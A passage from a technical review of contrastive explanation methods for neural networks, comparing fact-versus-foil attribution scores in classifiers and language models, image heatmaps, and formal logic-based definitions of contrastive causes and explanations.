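Unrelated scores (ρ = 0) give *r* = 0.71. By this rough standard, the figures of 0.70 to 0.78 for most of the GPT-2 models are about what one would get if the evidence for the foil had no connection with the evidence for the fact. They don't show that the foil is redundant. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, and rank correlations behave slightly differently.)

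RoBERTa's figures are well above 0.71, which could happen in two ways. The same words could count for the fact and against the foil, making ρ negative. A ρ of −0.62 would give the 0.90 of the smallest RoBERTa model on occupations. Alternatively, the foil's scores could be small. If they vary half as much as the fact's, *r* is 0.89 even when the two sets of scores are unrelated. Small foil scores would also explain why the rankings agree more when the model is certain, since a text with hardly any evidence for the foil leaves little to subtract.

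Training pushes classifiers towards the first case. At each step, ordinary gradient descent changes each class's final-layer weights by an amount proportional to the gap between the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the rest) and the predicted probability. These gaps add up to zero, so whatever raises one class lowers the others by the same total. With two classes, each row of weights ends up close to the negative of the other, and the logit of "positive" is roughly half of its lead over "negative". This probably explains the near-perfect agreement on sentiment. Eberle and colleagues similarly suggest that with only one alternative, LRP already takes it into account.

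All but one of T5's figures are below 0.71. A correlation of 0.38 requires ρ to be about 0.7, which means that words with a high score for the fact also tended to score high for the foil. This is probably because T5 had to write the label as text, so "nurse" competed with the whole vocabulary and not only with four other occupations. RoBERTa and GPT-2 instead had a final layer with one output per class. Anything in a biography that makes an occupation a likely next word will raise T5's logits for "nurse", "surgeon" and "dentist" together. A foil-free score includes this shared evidence, while the logit difference cancels it. GPT-2 is also a language model but was used here with a classification layer, which suggests that the number of competing outputs matters more than whether a model can generate text.

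Eberle and colleagues also measured how evenly each explanation spread its scores over the words. Naming a foil generally made little difference, except in T5. They warn that five or eight classes may be too few, and too unlike each other, for contrast to matter much, and that a dataset with hundreds of closely related labels might give a different result. Yin and Neubig (2022) found that in language models, which often have tens of thousands of outputs, scores computed without a foil usually favour the token just before the prediction.

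## Which alternative to compare with when a model has thousands of outputs

The factors that make a language model score a word above most of its vocabulary can differ from those that make it score the word above one particular alternative. In an example from Yin and Neubig, a translation model has begun translating "You cannot bring your dog here" as "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and continues with "votre", the polite French word for "your". Without a foil, only words in the English sentence scored highly. Those words account for the meaning of "votre", which the familiar form "ton" shares. With "ton" as the foil, the polite forms "Vous" and "pouvez" also scored highly.

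The choice of next word can determine grammar, number, gender, tone and meaning at once, and a score computed without a foil adds up the evidence for all of these. This is less of a problem for a classifier that chooses among five occupations, because its labels are all the same kind of word.

### Three scores with a foil

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing scores. In the table, *q* is the model's output for a token, such as its logit, *x*ᵢ is the vector for the *i*th input token, and *q*₋ᵢ is the output when that vector is set to zero. ∇ is the gradient with respect to *x*ᵢ, and double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

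| Method | Without a foil | With a foil |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇*q*(fact)‖ | ‖∇(*q*(fact) − *q*(foil))‖ |
| Gradient × input | ∇*q*(fact) · *x*ᵢ | ∇(*q*(fact) − *q*(foil)) · *x*ᵢ |
| Erasure | *q*(fact) − *q*₋ᵢ(fact) | [*q*(fact) − *q*₋ᵢ(fact)] − [*q*(foil) − *q*₋ᵢ(foil)] |

For gradient × input and erasure, the contrastive score is the token's score for the fact minus its score for the foil. Subtracting scores doesn't work for the gradient norm. If a token's gradient is (3, 0) for the fact and (0, 3) for the foil, both L1 norms are 3 and their difference is 0, but the contrastive gradient is (3, −3), which has an L1 norm of 6. The gradient norm is also never negative, so it can show that a token mattered to the choice but not which of the two words it favoured.

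### A test on grammar

Yin and Neubig used BLiMP to test whether the foil improves the scores. BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They treated the grammatical word as the fact and the other as the foil. They used simple rules to identify the earlier word that determines which is grammatical, here "Katherine", and measured how high each method ranked it.

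They measured this by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right word's rank. A method scores 1 if it always ranks the right word first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. The table gives some of the GPT-2 results and the score for a random ranking. Distance is the average number of tokens from the evidence to the predicted word.

| What must agree | Distance | Random | Gradient × input, no foil | With foil | Erasure, no foil | With foil |
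|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and name, in gender | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 |
| "This" or "these" and the next word | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 |
| The same, with an adjective between | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 |
| Subject and verb, with another noun between | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |

On average, naming a foil improved the rankings for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. It made them worse in the second row, apparently because gradient × input without a foil favoured the last token, which happened to be the right one. That method was almost perfect when "these" came directly before the noun, but with one adjective in between (third row) it scored 0.354, below the random ranking. Yin and Neubig found that the benefit of a foil generally grew with the distance to the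 evidence.

In one of the other exceptions, contrast lowered GPT-Neo's erasure score from 0.960 to 0.556 on sentences such as "Even these trucks have often slowed", where the foil was "ever" and the evidence was "even". Many of the sentences are also too short to test much. A random ranking scored 0.853 on one of the subject-verb sets because so few words come before the verb.

The rules record what English grammar requires, which may not be what the model used, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) left out two of the sets for this reason. In "Many people have hidden away", a model could get the plural from "many" as well as from "people", but the rules accept only "people".

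Their own method relies on each layer of a transformer adding a vector to a running total, which makes the final logit a sum of contributions. They divided each layer's attention contribution among the tokens it drew on, then corrected for how vectors in later layers mix information from several tokens. The contrastive score is again the fact's total minus the foil's. This score matched the grammatical evidence better than the three older contrastive scores did, and the correction for mixing helped most when the evidence was far away.

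In one example, GPT-2 chose "has" rather than "have" because the subject was "report". The three older scores disagreed with one another, and none singled out "report". Every method used the same fact and foil, so two researchers can agree on the question and still get different answers if they use different methods.

### Foils that need the same evidence

Nobody can read 10,000 explanations of one word, so Yin and Neubig looked for groups of foils with similar explanations of why GPT-2 predicted the fact instead. Their facts were the ten most common words in each major part of speech, and their foils were the 10,000 most common tokens. For each fact, they scored every foil in 500 sentences from Wikipedia, joined each foil's scores into one list, and used a clustering algorithm to group the foils with similar lists.

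For the fact "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself", "hers" and their capitalised forms. GPT-2's own word vectors would have given a different group, since the nearest neighbours of "she" include "he" and "they". For "page", one group contained plural nouns such as "tabs" and "icons". For "black", one group contained colours and another contained words such as "Asian", "English" and "American". In a sentence about general relativity, where the next words were presumably "black holes", the word "relativity" helped the model predict "black" rather than the other colours.

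The groups also suggested reasons for some mistakes. When GPT-2 produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, the influential words were often a gender-neutral name, or names and pronouns of the other gender.

The evidence consists of selected examples, and the labels fit some groups loosely. Yin and Neubig describe one of the groups for "man" as inanimate nouns, but it includes "mouse" and "fish". They used only the two gradient methods because, they say, erasure takes too much computation. But by their formula, one run with a token removed gives new logits for every foil at once, whereas gradients normally need a separate calculation for each foil.

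### Zebras, elephants and bull mastiffs

Image researchers had already met the problem of many outputs. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, studied networks that choose among 1,000 classes. They used LRP to trace each class's logit back to the pixels of photographs containing both a zebra and an elephant. The heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were almost the same, and each showed both animals. Their explanation is that relevance can only flow back through the units that the image activated, and these are the same whichever class the calculation starts from.

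To fix this, they subtracted a heatmap for "non-zebra" and kept only the positive values. They built "non-zebra" in two ways. One spread the zebra's score equally over all other classes, and the other reversed the sign of the zebra's weights in the last layer. With either method, the remaining heatmap showed only the zebra.

They then covered a small patch around the most relevant pixel in each of 50,000 pictures and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. In AlexNet, an early image network, the average fall was 0.162 with ordinary LRP and 0.209 and 0.203 with the two contrastive versions. In the larger VGG16, the falls were 0.371, 0.384 and 0.391 in the same order, but guided backpropagation, an older method without a foil, produced a larger fall of 0.448.

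Using all the other classes together as the foil works well for separating a zebra from an elephant, but is much less useful for separating two kinds of dog. Gu and colleagues report that similar classes still received similar heatmaps.

In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) instead used one class at a time as the foil. They calculated the network's error as if the foil were the correct label, and used the gradient of that error to produce the heatmap. When the network is nearly certain of the fact, this gradient is close to the gradient of the logit difference.

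When heatmaps were computed for a photograph of a bull mastiff, with each of the 999 other classes as the foil, most were the same and highlighted the dog's face. The face is a reasonable answer to both "Why a bull mastiff rather than a golf ball?" and "Why a bull mastiff rather than a minibus?" When the foil was a boxer, a similar breed, the heatmap highlighted the snout. So even when a model has hundreds of foils, only a few may change the explanation.

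### Explaining failures on benchmarks

Each sentence in BLiMP contains one planned choice between two words. But for real failures, somebody has to find both the wrong word and the word that should have replaced it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, attempted this for failures on four standard benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards.

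Their fact is the wrong token that the model produced, and their foil is a token that would have led to a better answer. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, divides the logit difference between them among the input tokens. A positive score means that a token favoured the mistake, and a negative score means that it favoured the foil. The pair of tokens comes from a procedure with three steps:

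1. Four large language models each look for the earliest token at which the output left the correct path. Human annotators check the cases where at least two of them agree.
2. The researchers look through the model's ten highest-ranked tokens at that position and take the highest one that would put the answer right. If there is none, they try the ten highest from a larger Qwen3 model. If that fails as well, they choose a suitable token themselves.
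3. They discard the pair unless the wrong token leads the foil by more than 1 in logits, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

The first step is not very exact. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four models named exactly the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases. Allowing a gap of three tokens raises this to 87 to 89 per cent, but a gap that size can change the question being asked, because each position in a text has its own competing words.

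In the second step, Tan and colleagues require that substituting the foil restores the correct path. Their appendix describes a weaker condition, that the foil would plausibly lead to a more correct continuation. Testing the stronger condition means running the model again from the new token, while the weaker one relies on somebody's judgement.

Most failures had no usable pair.

| Benchmark | Task | Average prompt length in tokens | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
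|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

Finding a foil was the main obstacle. About two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, and more than a third on the other two benchmarks, dropped out at this step. On EvalPlus, finding the first wrong token was even harder, and 43 per cent of failures dropped out there.

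These percentages imply about 196 usable pairs, about 145 of them from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2. A statistical appendix describes its sample as all 57 clean failures from those three benchmarks. The two counts are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how many cases the general findings are based on.

### What the scores showed

In most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, annotators could see a reason for the mistake in the scores of the input tokens. Usually the model had given too little weight to something relevant. One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its score was not negative, whereas in the 4-billion-parameter model it clearly was.

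The opposite error was also common, particularly in code. One task was to list the even digits between two numbers, given in either order. The model wrote "range(a" where the correct program needed "range(min", and an irrelevant "(a" earlier in the prompt had a high score.

When the input scores did not explain an error, Tan and colleagues traced the relevance through the layers. In one case, the model had to repeat a request and then suggest product names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request but then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets, with a logit lead of 5.25. The evidence for the brackets overtook the evidence for "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in layers 18, 20 and 23. The trace shows where the wrong token took the lead, but not why it gained more in those layers.

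The method did worst on mathematics, where this tracing still left a substantial share of the failures unexplained. In one failure, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415. It had written "1.4" and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The model made an arithmetic error rather than misreading a word in the prompt. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors may require analyzing individual neurons.

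Whether a token received "too little" weight depends on how much the annotator thinks it deserved. Two annotators chose the same type of failure in only 39 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their definitions. Afterwards they agreed in 83 per cent of cases from EvalPlus, the only benchmark with a published figure for the second round.

In a test on 60 failures that did not depend on such judgements, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of LRP, and 3.7 with a plain gradient method. The result is good evidence that the scores identified tokens that the mistake depended on. It doesn't show that the foil helped, because the test compared scoring methods, not scores with and without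 a foil. The test also counted any change of first choice as a success, even if the new token was wrong too.

The same pairs can be used to compare models. On the IFEval failures of the smallest model, the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters mostly preferred the foil, and the scores of the instruction, the rest of the prompt and the answer so far all became more negative. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models improve for the right reasons. Part of the shift is expected, because the scores break down the logit difference, which had itself become negative. The change in the instruction's role is more informative, since the instruction did not count against the mistake at all in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones.

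All these findings concern failures that one token could have repaired, and that is a consequence of how the study chose its foils.

### What each way of choosing a foil favours

The correct answer is an easy foil to name when there are only five occupations to choose from, but a sentence can continue correctly in many ways. Requiring a foil that corrects the output also biases the sample toward simple mistakes, because a wrong plan carried out over several sentences may have no single token that would correct it.

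The runner-up is easier to find, because the model already ranks its outputs. But in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the runner-up may differ only trivially from the fact. For the fact "black", Yin and Neubig found a group of colours that began with "Black" and "white" and also included "BLACK". If "Black" is the runner-up, the explanation will be about capital letters. Runner-up foils favour such fine distinctions over the ones a reader is likely to care about.

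If the user chooses the foil, the explanation at least answers their question. But they may name an output the model was never close to producing. As the bull mastiff example shows, the explanation then tends to give the general evidence for the fact. That explanation isn't wrong, but the user may think it is specific to their foil when hundreds of others would have produced the same one.

A group of foils avoids having to pick one. To ask why a model wrote "he" rather than any feminine pronoun, one can compare the probability of "he" with the total probability of the group *G*:

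log(*p*_fact / Σ *p*ₖ) = *z*_fact − log Σ exp(*z*ₖ), with both sums over the members of *G*

The gradient of this quantity weights each member by its share of the group's probability. If "she" has a probability of 0.09 and "herself" 0.01, "she" gets 90 per cent of the weight, so the explanation is nearly the same as with "she" alone. Equal weights would give "herself" as much influence as "she", although the model was much less likely to write it.

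Researchers also need a way to choose the group. If they take it from a grammar book, they assume that the model divides up its vocabulary as grammarians do. They can instead derive groups from the model, as Yin and Neubig did, but then they must compute thousands of contrastive explanations before they know which foils belong together.

Tan and colleagues checked how much their choice of foil mattered. For 12 failures, they tried three other plausible foils each and found that on average 7.51 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. They conclude that the findings are stable. But the wrong token was the same in every comparison, so considerable overlap was likely anyway. The replacement foils were also reasonable continuations of the same sentence. The check gives little evidence about what would happen if a researcher replaced the correct answer with the runner-up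 or with a remote foil.

### Comparing two prompts instead of two outputs

Researchers also use "contrastive" for methods that compare two inputs. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was". Its method builds on the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from inside the model by the output matrix *W* to see which words score highest. In the middle layers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, each prompt alone gave words such as "not" and "more". Subtracting the second prompt's vector from the first gave "delicious", "crispy" and "flavor", and subtracting the first from the second gave "grooming" and "Paw".

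The difference between the two kinds of contrast is clear from the formulas. A contrast between outputs takes one vector and two rows of the matrix:

(*w*_fact − *w*_foil) · *h*

A contrast between prompts takes two vectors and the whole matrix:

*W*(*h*_hot − *h*_cold)

The first gives a single number, the fact's lead over the foil, while the second gives a number for every word in the vocabulary and uses no foil. In Miller's terms, the second prompt changes the cause and a foil changes the effect. Computing (*w*_fact − *w*_foil) · (*h*_hot − *h*_cold) combines the two and shows how much larger the fact's lead over the foil is with the first prompt than with the second.

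Activation patching compares two prompts by intervening on the model. The researcher runs the model on both, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and observes whether the output changes. Tuomi used patching in Phi-2 to confirm the route by which "hot" changes the meaning of "dog". Like a probe, the subtraction alone can show only that information is present.

The choice of the second prompt affects the result much as the choice of a foil does. When Tuomi started only one of the prompts with "the" instead of "The", the highest-ranked food word fell from rank 3 to rank 12 at layer 20, although the food words recovered in later layers. The words also vary between networks. Five networks that differed only in their random starting values all drew the same distinction, but their ten highest words for that contrast had an average overlap of 0.08. Tuomi chose the published examples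 from several hundred readings.

A pair of prompts works well when the researcher can plan the question in advance. When a failure has already happened, such as in a GAIA2 task with 12,000 tokens of history, a matching prompt without the problem is often hard to construct, as Tan and colleagues point out. Their method needs only a second output.

### Saying what the score explains, and foils longer than one token

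Even with a fact and a foil, a score for generated text can be ambiguous, because a language model reads its own earlier words as input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes that anyone who reports such a score should state what quantity it explains, what is held fixed, which output it concerns, what process generated that output, and which features can receive a score.

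Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est". If only prompt tokens can, the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but the first explains why an adjective was likely to come next, and the second explains why that adjective was "noir".

Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the total and the question 25 per cent. The model wrote those words in response to the question, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the question mattered less. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. It could easily arise with failures like the unwanted comma, where the model's half-finished sentence can receive credit alongside the instruction.

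Nguyen's list has no separate entry for a foil, so the foil has to be part of the quantity explained, such as the logit of "noir" minus the logit of "blanc". The output in the list can also be a whole phrase, whose log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. One could compare two phrases the same way, but the result is more complicated than a logit difference.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Geneva", a single token in this example, and the user had expected "New York", which takes two. Then

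log *p*(Geneva) − log *p*(New York) = (*z*_Geneva − *z*_New) − log *p*(York | New)

The bracket is the ordinary logit difference at the first token. Using it alone makes "New" the foil, which could equally be the start of "New Delhi". The last term accounts for this by including how likely "York" is after "New". But to compute that term, the model needs "New" as input, and "New" isn't in its actual answer. Unless the researcher assigns scores only to the prompt, the explanation of "Geneva" will give part of the credit to "New".

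The foil's length also affects the comparison, because each further token multiplies the phrase's probability by a number no greater than 1. A long foil therefore tends to have a lower probability than a short one, even if it is just as good an answer. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens would reduce this effect, but it changes the quantity that the scores explain.

Tan and colleagues propose contrasts between phrases or reasoning steps as future work, because some failures build up over several steps and have no single wrong token. For those failures, the foil would have to be another line of reasoning, and there may be many correct ones.

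## Continuous scores or a yes-or-no selection of factors

The difference condition determines which causes belong in the answer, whereas the contrastive measure only ranks them. Someone who asks why a model output "dentist" rather than "surgeon" therefore gets a score for every word in the biography. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave the problem of using the scores to select causes for future work.

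### Where to cut the ranking

The simplest selection keeps a fixed number of top-ranked factors. When Jacovi and colleagues study a model's mistakes in natural language inference, they keep only the word or pair of neighbouring words with the highest score against each foil. This always gives a short explanation, even when no factor matters much. In their experiment on biographies, they masked names and pronouns and ranked the foils by the effect. The top foil for "paralegal" was "attorney", with an average score of 0.105, while the top foil for "physician" was "professor", with an average score of 0.006. A list of top foils would not show that the first effect is 17 times the second.

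A minimum score avoids this, but somebody has to choose it. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. When the model answered "entailment", word overlap scored 0.433 against "neutral" and 0.006 against "contradiction", so almost any minimum would select only "neutral". But for "attorney" in the biographies, the three highest scores were 0.013, 0.005 and 0.004, and there is no obvious place to set the minimum.

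The model's own choice supplies a less arbitrary threshold. One can select a factor if removing it puts the foil ahead of the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg had a similar idea in their contrastive highlights, which mark the part of a text that flips the decision. Let *m* = *u* · *h* be the fact's lead over the foil before the removal and *m*′ its lead afterwards. The score is σ(*m*) − σ(*m*′), and the foil overtakes the fact exactly when *m*′ is negative, which means that σ(*m*′) is below ½. A factor therefore reverses the pair exactly when

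δ > σ(*m*) − ½

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the factor, so for one biography and one foil, selecting the factors that reverse the choice is the same as cutting the ranking at this value.

In the earlier biography with the words "medical center", "oral" and "braces", "dentist" led "surgeon" by 1, so the cut is 0.231. "Oral" scored 0.462 and is selected, while "braces" scored 0.109 and isn't. "Dentist" led "accountant" by 3, so the cut for that pair is 0.453. "Oral" scored exactly 0.453 against "accountant" because masking it leaves the two occupations tied, so no single factor reverses their order.

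The cut depends on the foil, so comparing scores across foils can mislead. If removing a factor lowers the lead over one foil from 4 to 1, the factor scores 0.251, well below the cut of 0.482. If removing it lowers the lead over another foil from 0.3 to −0.1, it scores only 0.099, but this is above the cut of 0.074. Dividing the fall in the lead by the original lead would set the cut at 1 for every foil, and the two cases would score 0.75 and 1.33. However, this ratio becomes very large when the two outputs start nearly level.

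Raising the foil's score above the fact's doesn't guarantee that the model outputs the foil. Suppose the fact is "dentist" and the foil is "surgeon", and masking a phrase changes the logits of "dentist", "surgeon" and "accountant" from 4, 3 and 2 to 1, 2 and 3. "Surgeon" now scores higher than "dentist", but the model outputs "accountant". A researcher has to decide whether the foil only needs to outscore the fact or must become the model's output.

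Both requirements are stricter than Lipton's. He asks only whether a cause of the fact has a counterpart for the alternative, so the cause need not be strong enough to decide the outcome. A reference to teeth could meet his condition even in a biography with so much other dental vocabulary that removing the reference changes almost nothing.

### Two words that do the same job

Redundant causes also escape a ranking of single factors. Suppose "dentist" leads "surgeon" by 1 if a biography contains word A, word B or both, and trails by 1 if it contains neither. This biography contains both. Masking either word leaves the lead at 1, so each scores 0. Masking both gives

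σ(1) − σ(−1) = 0.462

which is well above the cut at 0.231. The smallest set whose removal reverses the choice is {A, B}, yet a ranking of single words would put A and B at the bottom, next to words that the model ignored.

The cut still works if the ranking includes sets of factors, but a 100-word biography has 4,950 pairs of words and 161,700 triples. Jacovi and colleagues searched over single words and neighbouring pairs, so their search would find {A, B} only if the two words were next to each other.

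If the model instead needs both words to prefer "dentist", masking either one reverses the choice. Each word scores 0.462, and so does the pair, so adding the individual scores would count the same effect twice. There are now two minimal sets, {A} and {B}, and each fully answers the question of what would have changed the choice.

### Miller's definition of a contrastive cause

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, formalizes the difference condition without a threshold. He uses structural causal models, in which each variable has a function that computes its value from the others. His example is a program that identifies arthropods from five features.

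| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

For any other combination, the program outputs "Unknown".

Miller takes his account of causes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of feature values is an actual cause of an output if both occurred, changing those values would have prevented the output, and no smaller subset meets these conditions. The test may hold other variables at their actual values. Any part of an actual cause is a partial cause. When the program outputs "Bee", each of the five features is an actual cause by itself, since changing any one of them gives a different output.

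The answer to "Why a bee rather than a fly?" is a pair, made up of the actual values of some features and the values they would need for the foil. It must meet five conditions:

1. The actual values are a partial cause of the fact. The stinger passes, and so do the six legs.
2. The foil is false. The program did not output "Fly".
3. In some hypothetical situation, the alternative values are a partial cause of the foil. If the animal had two wings and no stinger, the lack of a stinger would be a cause of "Fly".
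4. The actual and alternative values differ for every feature in the pair. This is the difference condition, and it rules out the legs and both facts about the eyes, which bees and flies share.
5. The pair is as large as the other conditions allow, so it leaves out no relevant difference.

Two pairs pass: a stinger rather than none, and four wings rather than two. They stay separate despite the fifth condition because each feature alone is a complete actual cause of "Bee", and a partial cause can't be larger than the cause it belongs to.

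Removing only the stinger makes the program output "Unknown", so changing a single contrastive cause may not be enough to produce the foil. Miller proves that changing all the contrastive causes together produces it, if they are consistent with each other. The example also illustrates Lipton's reply to Temple, because someone who knows only the number of wings can still answer the contrastive question.

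The definition handles redundancy better than single scores do. In the example with words A and B, preventing "dentist" requires removing both words, so {A, B} is an actual cause and each word is a partial cause. Each word also meets the other conditions, so both appear in the answer despite scoring 0.

But the definition treats every partial cause alike, which is a serious problem for a neural network. The arthropod program has five inputs and changes its output whenever one of them is wrong. A confident text classifier may keep its output until a dozen words are removed, and many different sets of a dozen might be enough. Every word in any of those sets is a partial cause, however little it contributes, so the selection could include much of the biography.

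Miller further narrows the answer from causes to explanations, which must tell the person asking something they were unsure of. In his example of a planning program, someone who already knows one of two relevant goals needs to hear only about the other. This definition can also leave nothing to explain, since someone who knows the whole arthropod table and sees the output "Bee" can infer the stinger and the wings. For people who don't know how a program works, Miller gives a more general definition in which the explanation can include one of the program's rules.

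### When the absence of a match explains a fire

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, found that this last step can give absurd answers. In one example, a forest burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where benzine has spilled. Someone asks why there was a fire rather than no fire. They know that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine on the ground.

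Miller's definition gives four answers. One is that someone dropped a match rather than not dropping it, and another is that nobody dropped a match rather than somebody dropping one. The other two are the same contrasts for benzine, and none of the four involves lightning.

The fault comes from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of an explanation, on which Miller built. That definition counts "lightning and no match" as an explanation of the fire, although the missing match is irrelevant. The contrastive version can then keep the missing match and drop the lightning.

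McAreavey and Liu repair this in two ways. The first uses Halpern's later definition, which requires an explanation to be enough to bring about the fact in every situation the person considers possible. This rules out the absence of a match but keeps the match and the lightning. However, it cites the match without the benzine, because the person could work out that the benzine was there. The philosopher Borner objects that such explanations leave people with riddles. The second repair uses Borner's own definition, which omits a fact only if the person already believes it. It offers the match and the benzine as potential explanations and the lightning as an actual one. Both repairs are imperfect, since they also accept the fire itself as an explanation of why there was a fire.

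All three versions fit one template, as long as the fact and the foil can't both be true. The contrastive explanation combines part of an explanation of the fact with part of an explanation of the foil in a hypothetical situation, and keeps as many as possible of the variables whose values differ between the two. The template works with any definition of a non-contrastive explanation, but that definition's faults carry over to the contrastive version. Even with a foil chosen, one still has to define what counts as a cause.

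### Sets that guarantee the output and sets that change it

Researchers in formal explainability use logic to prove which features a decision depends on. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the output if they are free to take other values. A set is minimal if no feature in it is superfluous, so two minimal sets can differ in size.

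Their example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read something or skip it. The user skips anything long, reads anything short that starts a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. Suppose the item is short, starts a new thread and has a known author, so the tree outputs "reads". There are two contrastive explanations:

- {length}, because the user would skip a long item
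- {thread, author}, because the user would skip a follow-up by an unknown author

There are also two abductive explanations, {short, new thread} and {short, known author}. (Ignatiev and colleagues list only {short, new thread}, but by their own rules a short item by a known author always gets read.)

Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, which means that it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. The overlap is necessary because guaranteeing "reads" requires blocking every possible way to reach "skips". Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this relation always holds, and that each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the abductive explanations. In the simple case of the redundant words A and B, the choice changes only if both are removed,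 so the contrastive explanation is {A, B} and the two abductive explanations are {A} and {B}.

It follows that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. If the foil is "any other output", the contrastive question only groups the same features differently, without adding or removing any. This gives a precise form to Ruben's complaint about "rather than not".

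With a named foil, this result no longer applies. To find an explanation for a named foil, Ignatiev and colleagues let every feature vary, so that the foil is possible, and then fix one feature after another at its actual value as long as the foil remains possible. The features they can't fix form a minimal set. By the same reasoning about hitting sets, fixing at least one feature from every minimal set for "surgeon" guarantees that the output isn't "surgeon", but not that it is "dentist".

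### How many sets there are, and what they cost to find

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every abductive and contrastive explanation for each input in six datasets, using classifiers made of many small decision trees. The average input had between 2 and 67 contrastive explanations, depending on the dataset. These were usually smaller than the abductive ones, with average sizes between 1.4 and 3.6 features, and many contained a single feature. Listing all the explanations for one input took under 3 seconds on average for five of the datasets and about 17 seconds for the German credit data.

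They also compared these sets with SHAP, a popular method that gives every feature a continuous score. The classifier distinguished real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they pooled the pixels from the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 pixels on average, and took the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP scores. The two groups shared 40 per cent of their pixels, which is well above the roughly 8 per cent expected by chance but still less than half.

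The sets explained why SHAP gave high scores to pixels at the edge of the image, which the scores alone did not show. Many of those pixels were contrastive explanations by themselves, since changing one was enough to change the output. The generated digits often had a few grey pixels at the edge, which real ones rarely had, and the classifier had learned to detect them.

Computation time depends on the model. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that for a single decision tree, the time needed to compute all contrastive explanations grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of features. For neural networks, each check requires proving that no combination of values for the free features can change the output. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive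 Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can find this set in practice, and that going through the contrastive sets is often faster than searching for the smallest abductive explanation directly.

These definitions also count any change that could alter the output, however unlikely. If the features are words, a single word may qualify because one strange replacement out of 50,000 changes the output. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) describes a compromise in which a set qualifies only if changing its features has more than a given probability of altering the class. This restores some of the graded information, but someone has to choose the threshold.

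### Things that are not in the input

Masking can score only what is present, but the reason for a choice may be something missing. In Miller's example of the crow, the answer to "Why not a magpie?" was that the bird had no white patches. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call such absences pertinent negatives. For a handwritten 3, these might be the missing strokes on the left that would turn it into an 8. Their method looks for a minimal set of features whose presence is sufficient for the classification and a minimal set whose absence is necessary for it. They tested it on handwritten digits, procurement fraud and measurements of brain activity.

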